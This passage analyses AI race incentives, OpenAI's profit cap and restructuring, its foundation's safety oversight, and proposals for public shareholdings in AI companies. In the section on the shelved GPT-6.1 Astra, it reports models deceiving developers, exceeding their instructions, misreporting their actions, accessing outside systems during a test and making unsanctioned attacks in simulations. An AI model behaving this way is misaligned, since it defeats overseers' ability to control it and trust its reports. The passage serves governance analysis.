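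For example, let the cost be 1, the chance of safety 80% and the loss to each player 10. If the winner takes everything, the players deploy once the system is worth 1.25. But deployment is worthwhile for the leader only if the system is worth more than 3.75, and for the two players together only if it is worth more than 6.25. Giving the rival 40% of the value would raise the deployment point to 6.25. An equal split would remove the reason to go first.

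In this model, a gift to the public raises the deployment point much less if the rival doesn't care about the gift. Giving away the same 40% would raise it only to about 2.1, and reaching 6.25 would take 80%. A dollar paid to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing twice as much as a dollar given to the public, because it increases the loser's payoff as well as reducing the winner's.

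Tan proposes combining sharing with liability. The leader would post capital before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not an accident followed. This avoids having to collect from a bankrupt firm, or from anyone after a global catastrophe. To close the gap completely, the leader would have to post twice the loss each player would suffer. Tan accepts that this is impossible for the worst disasters, though smaller amounts would still help.

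Enforcement is harder if the players are countries, as they are in Tan's model. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an authority with power over both sides, and that none exists. Kapelko also shows that if labs pool computing power and data, they deploy sooner and with less safety research behind them, unless they pay a fee that funds such research.

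Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much prize sharing could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The three labs compete for a commercial prize that is half of everything they could win together. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when they race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the prize were only a quarter of the total, the labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the risk would fall to 49%.

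The labs could reach that point by pooling half the prize and dividing it equally among themselves. If they gave that half to the public instead, the prize would still make up a third of what remained, because the losers would get nothing extra. A clause that took the same percentage of everything the labs earned would leave the prize's share at half and the race as fast as before. Even equal division reduces risk much less than a common limit on capability research, which lowers it to 6% in the same model. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a common limit.

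Some developers might hold back without sharing anything. Fudenberg and Koh found that two profit-seeking firms always race if the shared risk of disaster is low enough, but that racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. This conflicts with Tan's result that the size of the disaster doesn't matter. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits while they pause and can respond if a rival speeds up, whereas Tan's game ends with the first deployment. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a windfall clause can add the most when the risk is low or moderate, or when firms underestimate it.

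The race models of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to include explicit shareholdings between AI developers. The closest case they cover is the extreme one in which rivals act as a single company. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can cause premature deployment even where firms maximising their joint profit would deploy at the best time for society. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a crowded enough market race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value, and consolidation can improve welfare.

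But joint profit leaves out harm to people who own no part of the companies. Developers that shared all their profits would have no reason to race each other, but they would all have reason to oppose any safety rule that lowered their total profit. None of them would gain customers by exposing another's dangerous system.

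## OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation's shareholding

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI had a rule that resembled a windfall clause. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could profit from the new arm only up to a limit. OpenAI (2019) set that limit at 100 times the investment for its first round of investors. It promised everything above the limit to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion.

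Described in the terms of the 2020 proposal, OpenAI's cap meant that investors owed 0% of their returns up to the ceiling and 100% above it. OpenAI negotiated the ceiling with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. It also expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff if it succeeded. On that forecast, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

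### What a cap does to the appetite for risk

A profit cap changes nothing when returns are far below it. Suppose careful development would return a certain $100 million to the investor in TechCrunch's example, while reckless development has a 15% chance of returning $1 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Reckless development is worth $150 million on average, with or without the cap, so an investor who cares only about money prefers it.

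The cap matters only when a gamble could take the return above it. In the next example, careful development returns $900 million for certain, and reckless development has an even chance of returning $2 billion or nothing. The table shows how these sums divide under a $1 billion cap and under ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit holds 26%.

| Who receives the money | Careful course (millions) | Reckless course, on average (millions) | Better financially |
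|---|---|---|---|
| Investors capped at $1 billion | $900 | $500 | Careful |
| Nonprofit that receives the excess | $0 | $500 | Reckless |
| Investors with 74% of the shares | $666 | $740 | Reckless |
| Nonprofit with 26% of the shares | $234 | $260 | Reckless |

The cap makes investors careful, because they bear the whole loss if a risky deployment fails and gain little extra if it succeeds. But it encourages the nonprofit to take risks, because the nonprofit receives nothing from cautious deployment and so has no payout to lose. The nonprofit controlled the company, so OpenAI had to rely on the board's commitment to its mission, and perhaps on the fact that returns above the cap seemed remote in 2019.

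Once returns exceed the ceiling, investors gain nothing from further growth, so they have no reason to risk the company for it. They also have no reason to mind a loss that leaves returns above the ceiling. If total returns fell from $3 billion to $1.1 billion, and both figures were above the ceiling, the nonprofit would bear the whole loss.

With ordinary shares, owners gain and lose in proportion to their holdings, so they all rank the careful and reckless courses by total value. In the example, switching from a cap to shares makes the investors prefer recklessness but reduces the nonprofit's gain from it from $500 million to $26 million. Whether the company becomes more or less careful depends on whether the investors or the nonprofit have more influence over the decision.

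### From the cap to ordinary shares

OpenAI removed its cap on returns on October 28, 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation still appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

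The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" without giving a number. The value of the foundation's stake at closing implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price would value it at about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

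A warrant pays off in extreme success and costs its holder nothing in a failure, so it restores some of the nonprofit's earlier incentive to gamble. Suppose one strategy would certainly raise the share price ninefold, and another has an even chance of raising it 17-fold or reducing it to zero. An ordinary shareholder would choose the first, since the second is worth only 8.5 times the starting price on average. The foundation's $130 billion of shares would be worth $1.17 trillion under the first strategy and an average of $1.105 trillion under the second. But if the warrant covered shares worth another $25 billion at the starting price (a hypothetical figure), it would add an average of $87.5 billion to the second strategy, and the foundation would do slightly better by gambling.

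The switch also gave the nonprofit more money in ordinary futures and less in the extreme ones for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $5 trillion. The nonprofit would do better with 26% of the shares if total returns stayed below about $6.8 trillion, and better with the cap if they went higher. At $20 trillion, it would have received $15 trillion under the cap, compared with $5.2 trillion from the shares plus whatever the warrant added.

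The shares may soon have a public price. OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for the offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1 OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested.

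### A promise that OpenAI could change

OpenAI never presented the cap as permanent. It warned in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes." *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold within ten years.

OpenAI removed its profit cap at about the time when the cap could begin to cost its earliest investors money. At a valuation of $500 billion, anyone who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion had already made more than 100 times their money on paper, ignoring dilution by later investors. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract talent. This explanation fits the worry that investors will avoid a developer that has promised its largest profits to someone else.

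O'Keefe and colleagues wanted developers to sign a windfall clause early, while a windfall was still remote and promising to share it cost little. OpenAI did roughly that with its profit cap. Its example suggests that a company may withdraw such a promise once it becomes expensive, unless someone independent has to agree to the withdrawal.

The excess returns belonged to the nonprofit, so its board formally had to agree to the exchange. It approved the exchange unanimously after taking independent financial advice. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on that board, and nearly all of its members were also due to serve on the new company's board. The distributor in the 2020 proposal would also be a weak safeguard if the developer's managers helped to run it.

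The more independent check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI had at first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, this plan would have left a separate charity with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security." In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejected the critics' legal arguments, but it gave up the plan after pressure from both attorneys general.

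The attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI but allowed the company to remove its profit cap. They also considered whether the nonprofit was getting fair value for what it gave up. An exchange can be fair on average across possible futures and still leave the public with much less than the cap would have in those where AI makes one company extraordinarily rich.

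### The conditions set by Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, each agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments to Delaware, and a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lists those to California.

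The most important commitment for safety concerns the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential dangers. The Decoder reported that the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman when OpenAI reorganised it in 2024. Under the 2025 plan, all three would also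 sit on the company's board, at least at first. OpenAI agreed that within a year one foundation director besides Kolter would also not serve on the company's board.

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose.

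Several of California's other conditions entitle Bonta's office to information, but none gives it an explicit veto. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The office can hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review major transactions. It can also take disputes to court, so it has the main powers of a forum in Bovens's sense.

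The memorandum is harder to change than the 2019 cap, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But the foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. OpenAI would probably have to notify Bonta first, because this would seem to count as a change of control, but notice only gives the state time to find grounds for a lawsuit.

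California also has money at stake. In the same memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties. Both sides stated that its growth would bring jobs and "material local and state tax revenue." The attorney general does not collect those taxes, so this is a mild form of revenue dependence. Still, an official who wanted to stop a profitable release would have to consider that OpenAI could leave the state after 21 days' notice.

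### The foundation as safety overseer and shareholder

The foundation may have to stop a release, and it also owns shares that could lose value if it does. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth, and that the stake will pay for the foundation's charitable work. The foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health research and protection against the risks of AI.

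At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, although later share sales may have reduced the foundation's percentage. The difference between OpenAI's September and December valuation targets would change the value of such a stake by $39 billion, more than the $25 billion commitment.

A defender of the arrangement can answer that the foundation would choose safety even if it cared only a little about its mission. In the earlier hypothetical choice between releasing now and delaying, a 26% shareholder would gain $0.13 billion from release, while the public would face $19 billion of expected harm that nobody would pay for. The foundation would prefer to delay if it counted even one cent of every dollar of that harm, whereas owners of the whole firm would have to count nearly three cents.

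But everyone in that example knows the chance of disaster is 5%. Real directors have to estimate the danger from incomplete tests. A large shareholding could make them more willing to believe reassuring results, so they could take less care without ever deciding to put money before safety.

The rule that directors consider only the mission doesn't fully solve this. It stops them from weighing the foundation's interests as a stockholder, but the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that medical research funded by OpenAI shares is one of those benefits. A court would also struggle to determine what a director was thinking when approving a release.

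Several critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways for the company to end up in control. Overlapping boards make this more likely, because most of the people who would have to overrule the company also help run it. OpenAI replied that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", and it agreed to train them every year in their separate duties to each board, with help from the company's own chief compliance officer.

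According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect most of its board, have no financial interest in the company. In 2019, OpenAI similarly let only directors without a stake vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. That rule would not remove the present conflict, because it dealt with directors' personal wealth and the stake belongs to the foundation itself.

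If Anthropic let the trustees choose who benefits from its planned Public Benefit Fund, the trustees would be in much the same position as OpenAI's foundation, though with 5% of the shares. OpenAI's offer of shares to the US government could create a similar conflict of interest for regulators.

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee, but the committee can halt a dangerous release directly, whereas electing directors is a slow way to stop one. The trustees also have to work alongside co-founders who control the general stockholder vote. A stronger design would give OpenAI's power to halt releases to people with as little financial interest as Anthropic's trustees.

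### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions honestly.

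OpenAI gave something up by scrapping Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came just before the company's developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was also trying to raise $30 billion that month. In August, it had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

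This is real evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, but much weaker evidence that the foundation's oversight works. Jain works for the company, and Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and described no role for the foundation's committee. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, managers may have acted because they expected it to intervene, or it may have had no influence at all.

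Business reasons could also explain the decision. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had intended the model to do more complex work with less human help, and customers have little use for an assistant that misreports what it has done. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it lost time and some sales but kept most of its investment. A company owned entirely by profit-seeking investors might have made the same choice.

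The decision also does not show that OpenAI's standard is high enough. GPT-6 had met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Jackson reports that in simulations this model made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including by creating fake identities to deceive developers.

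A better test of the foundation would be a release that managers wanted and the committee stopped. The Astra decision wasn't such a case, so it doesn't answer Weissman's complaint. But the committee could be effective without a public veto, since managers who expect a veto may never propose the release. The effect of the shareholding is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI has no public share price from which to estimate what the decision cost the foundation, and investors could have lost interest that autumn for many reasons.

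Soon afterwards, OpenAI lost David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports. He had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to judge, and his criticism should count against the idea that one cancelled release proves a company is careful. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the cause was the share price, competition or poor management, since any of these could damage a safety culture.

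In a policy statement, OpenAI also promised to support international methods for deciding when to slow or halt AI development, even if its models' capabilities improve more slowly as a result. As with the 2019 cap, OpenAI can revise this promise by itself.

Outsiders can judge such promises only if they learn about failures in time. Jackson reports that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. Bonta's office can use its quarterly meetings to ask who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and whether the committee had a say, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the answers.

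## Proposals for the American public to own shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of every large AI company. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government about 5% of OpenAI. A government that owned shares in AI companies would face the same conflict as OpenAI's foundation, which may have to stop a release that would raise the value of its own holding. The government's conflict could do more damage because the government sets safety rules for the whole industry.

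### The Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), or S. 4825, would impose a tax that companies pay in shares. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, or AI models above a certain size. Each company would issue new shares until a public fund held 50% of the total. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which criticises the plan, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100.

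Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, so the fund's share would not shrink. This would make selling shares an expensive way to raise money. If a company worth $200 billion sold $20 billion of new shares, the fund would gain $10 billion at the expense of the existing private owners. Those owners would benefit only if the company turned the $20 billion into more than $40 billion of value. Companies would have more reason to borrow instead, but a company with large debts has less money left to compensate the victims of an accident.

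AI companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. This too could make AI developers more judgment-proof. Google can pay for an AI accident out of its profits from search, but an independent AI company could pay only out of its own assets.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own any part of an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission.

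Under the U.S. Senate bill, the commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It has no duty to maximise the fund's returns. The directors it puts on company boards may pursue these goals even if doing so reduces the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. These provisions are a serious attempt to stop the fund from behaving like an ordinary investor. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a commissioner could defend almost any decision by appealing to one of them.

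The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the commission's votes as a way to "block decisions that hurt the American people." Half the votes could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, such as a merger. But boards and managers, not shareholders, decide on product releases. The commission would get the board seats its shares entitle it to, but even half the seats would stop a release only if the company's rules required board approval. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly.

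The bill might also weaken that committee. The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, and OpenAI's foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. The commission would probably get half of that class and an equal say in choosing directors. Anthropic's trustees might likewise have to share their power to elect most of its board.

Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its value, which Congress would spend on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion. If the payout came entirely from dividends, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders, who would own the other half of the shares, would receive as much as the fund. That would leave the companies much less money to compensate victims.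 The commission could sell shares instead, although the bill does not require it to. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its share of the votes would fall from 50% to about 30% within ten years.

### OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake

Altman's proposal is much smaller and leaves the companies in private hands. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wants every leading American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, or $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking from investors by December.

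Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as "very preliminary". OpenAI had outlined a public wealth fund in an April policy paper, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman considers a public stake the best way to share the gains from AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* notes that the plan would probably need approval from Congress and stops well short of government control.

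Some observers suspect other motives. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might want to befriend President Trump or win government contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, among other things.

These suspicions are understandable because the offer became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. But Altman had already been promoting the idea to the administration for months, so the delay can't have been the original reason for the offer, though it could have made it more urgent. Whatever Altman intended, there was a conflict of interest, because the government was deciding when OpenAI could sell a product while OpenAI was discussing a gift of more than $40 billion.

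### Trump, other developers and the position in December 2026

Trump liked the idea of a public stake before OpenAI's offer became known. On June 5 he told reporters that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, as Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reported. The stakes then under discussion ranged from 1% to 5%. Trump doesn't appear to have endorsed a particular plan since.

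The administration has taken stakes in other industries without a new law. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, including the chipmaker Intel. The government obtained them by converting loans or through existing laws on defence production and chip subsidies. None of these laws obviously allows a fund that pays dividends to citizens, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for one in June.

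Sanders's bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed public funds with stakes in AI, but the quoted proposals do not mention public ownership of half of the industry. In the passage quoted in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary, Musk called universal federal cheques the best answer to unemployment caused by AI and did not mention shares.

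Altman met Sanders privately after the senator announced the plan, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic stayed out of the June discussions about government stakes. Anthropic's later plan to give 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund would not give the government any ownership, as far as the company has said.

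Neither proposal had become law by early December. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in June. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. OpenAI does not appear to have transferred any shares. Interest in the idea has continued past the summer, however. In November, Wu (2026) wrote in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that Washington "has decided that it wants to own a piece" of AI, and compared the ways it could do so.

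### How ownership could weaken regulation

Safety regulation often lowers companies' profits, so if the public owns part of those companies, it can also lower the value of a public fund. Nathan Sanders (who is not the senator) and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that public ownership would tempt the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it was inappropriate. They expect the managers of a fund that owned part of Nvidia to support chip sales as eagerly as its private investors. In their view, AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up.

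Some supporters of paying tax in shares see the government's shared interest with investors as an advantage. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, quotes two of them, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who say that paying in shares "aligns the Treasury with investors" who want to preserve the value of their shares. This would help the Treasury collect what it is owed, since a company could no longer report high profits to shareholders and low ones to the tax authorities. But the same interest in share value is a problem for safety regulation, because it could make the government reluctant to restrict a risky but profitable deployment.

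Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill prohibits using the fund's money for bailouts, but it does not stop Congress from using other money, and Congress might be more willing to do so if a bankruptcy would wipe out part of every citizen's fund. Companies that expected a rescue would be less careful.

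Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather governments taxed AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and built public AI models that compete with private ones. Neither idea avoids the conflict entirely, because revenue from an energy tax would also fall if a regulator slowed the industry, and a government that built AI models would have to regulate its own product.

The federal government already has a large financial interest in AI profits, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, or 21 cents of each extra dollar. A 5% stake in the after-tax profit would raise the government's total interest to about 25 cents, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. If a 25-cent interest would corrupt a regulator, it is unclear why the existing 21-cent interest has not already done so.

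Public shareholding may make the financial cost of caution more visible than taxes do. Tax revenue falls slowly, and nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from a particular safety rule. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect for years to come, so it can drop within minutes of a regulator's announcement, and newspapers could report the public's loss the same day.

### What caution would cost each citizen

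The table assumes a population of 340 million and a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year. The middle column shows a hypothetical fund that owns 5% of each company the Sanders bill covers.

| | Sanders bill: 50% | 5% of the same companies | 5% of OpenAI alone, at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Value per person | $20,600 | $2,060 | $125 |
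| Yearly payment per person | $1,030 | $103 | $6 |
| Value lost per person if share prices fell 10% | $2,060 | $206 | $12.50 |
| Resulting cut in the yearly payment | $103 | $10 | 63 cents |

If a safety rule caused a loss of $2,060 for every American, few people would feel a loss of that size, because they would own no shares they could sell. They would see their payment fall from $1,030 to about $927, which is a weaker argument against the rule. Alaskans have lived through much larger changes; according to the U.S. Senate bill, their dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

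A 10% fall across the industry would also take much more than the delay of one model. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10% from $1.25 trillion, the Sanders fund would lose about $184 per person and the yearly payment would fall by $9. Even this overstates the loss, since some of OpenAI's customers would move to competitors, and the fund would own half of those too. The fund would therefore have little reason to object when a regulator held back a single company, but much more reason to object to a rule that slowed all of them. In the race models, such common rules seem to improve safety the most.

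Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

That exposure could make the public more careful, because a serious accident would also lower the value of AI shares. Suppose a delay costs the fund 10% of its value and eliminates the risk of an accident that would cost it 60%. The delay makes financial sense only if the chance of an accident is above about 17%. A disaster that killed many people could be worth a delay to prevent even if it were far less likely, so the fund's losses are a poor guide to how much caution is justified.

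The public seems to like the general idea of a fund. A Hoover Institution essay mentions recent polling in which a majority of American workers supported some kind of AI investment fund or dividend, though it gives no figures. Support for receiving the money doesn't show whether people would accept weaker safety rules to protect it. Pollsters could test this by asking people whether they would still want to delay a dangerous model if the delay reduced their payment by $100.

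### Whether votes and board seats would help

Public ownership might make up for the conflict by giving the government power inside the companies. A regulator usually learns only what a company must report or an inspector finds, but a director can ask to see internal test results before a release, question managers about them, and help replace a chief executive who hides bad news.

*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) questions whether this would amount to democratic control, because a few government experts would make complicated technical decisions without much transparency. Detailed legislation for private companies could be an alternative. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and report once a year on the positions its directors had taken. But the annual reports could not reveal important confidential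 information about a company, which would probably include the test results for an unreleased model. The public would therefore learn much less about why the directors had allowed the release of a dangerous system than about how the commission had voted on an auditor.

If the public owned half of every AI company, it would have little interest in which one won. It could therefore, in principle, tell all of them to slow down together, which no regulator or single developer can easily do. In Gan's race model, a common limit of this kind reduced risk far more than restraint by one lab.

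The bill appears to rule this out, because the commission may not use its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of companies in the same market. The rule is sensible because a common owner could also use its votes to raise prices, but telling every lab to postpone its next model would seem to break it too. An exception for published safety measures would preserve most of the protection for customers. As the bill stands, the fund would have a common owner's interest in the industry's total profit but would lack the power to end a race between labs.

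### A small stake without votes

A 5% stake would bring much less money and almost no influence. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* describes a state holding of 1%, 2% or 5% as possible "political insurance" for AI companies. It argues that any public stake should be structurally passive, so that governments can't decide what AI models may say or protect the companies they own from competition. Passive ownership would reduce these real dangers, but the public would also give up information and votes, which are the best safety reasons for owning shares.

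A small passive stake therefore gives the government a financial conflict of interest without any added control, but the conflict is tiny. In the earlier hypothetical example, a government with a 5% stake would gain $25 million if the company released an AI system now instead of delaying it, while the public would face $19 billion of expected harm that nobody would pay for. The government would choose delay if it valued avoiding each dollar of that harm at even a fifth of a cent. With a 50% stake, it would have to value it at 1.3 cents. No sensible official would knowingly accept a disaster for either gain, but a large holding could bias officials' judgement, as it could for OpenAI's foundation.

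The government also doesn't need shares to control releases. It delayed GPT-5.6 without owning any part of OpenAI. A passive stake wouldn't change its legal powers, but it would give the government a slight financial reason not to use them.

The bigger danger is how the government gets the shares. The Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as part of its approval of the company's merger with Nippon Steel, according to the American Action Forum. An AI company that wanted permission to release a model, or that was under investigation, could offer the government shares. Officials might not care about a dividend of $6 per person but still be eager to announce that they had won $42.6 billion for the American people. A harsh ruling against the company would then undermine the achievement they had announced.

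The Sanders bill is better protected against this kind of deal because it sets one percentage for every company above the revenue threshold, leaving companies and officials nothing to negotiate. Altman's suggestion that all leading developers give the same 5% would provide some of that protection, but only if Congress made the contribution compulsory. While it remains voluntary, a company can choose when to give or threaten to withdraw its offer.

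Some versions of the plan could also make a small stake matter more to voters. Axios reported that the shares might go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Parents who see a balance fall after a regulator's decision may react more strongly than people who receive a slightly smaller cheque.

A government that earns revenue from an industry can still regulate it. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which calls the incentives in Altman's offer "perverse", also points out that governments tightly control cigarettes even though they tax them. But cigarettes had been on sale for decades before governments restricted them, and the case for a public stake in AI has to allow for dangers that could develop much faster.

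### Whether regulators are lenient with government-owned plants

The best statistical evidence on how governments regulate what they own concerns air pollution and drinking water safety. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared American public and private facilities that do the same work under the same law. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

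They used regressions to separate the effect of ownership from other influences, such as past violations, facility size, the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county, differences between states and years, and, for utilities, the source of the water.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
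| Being a high-priority air pollution violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of drinking water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
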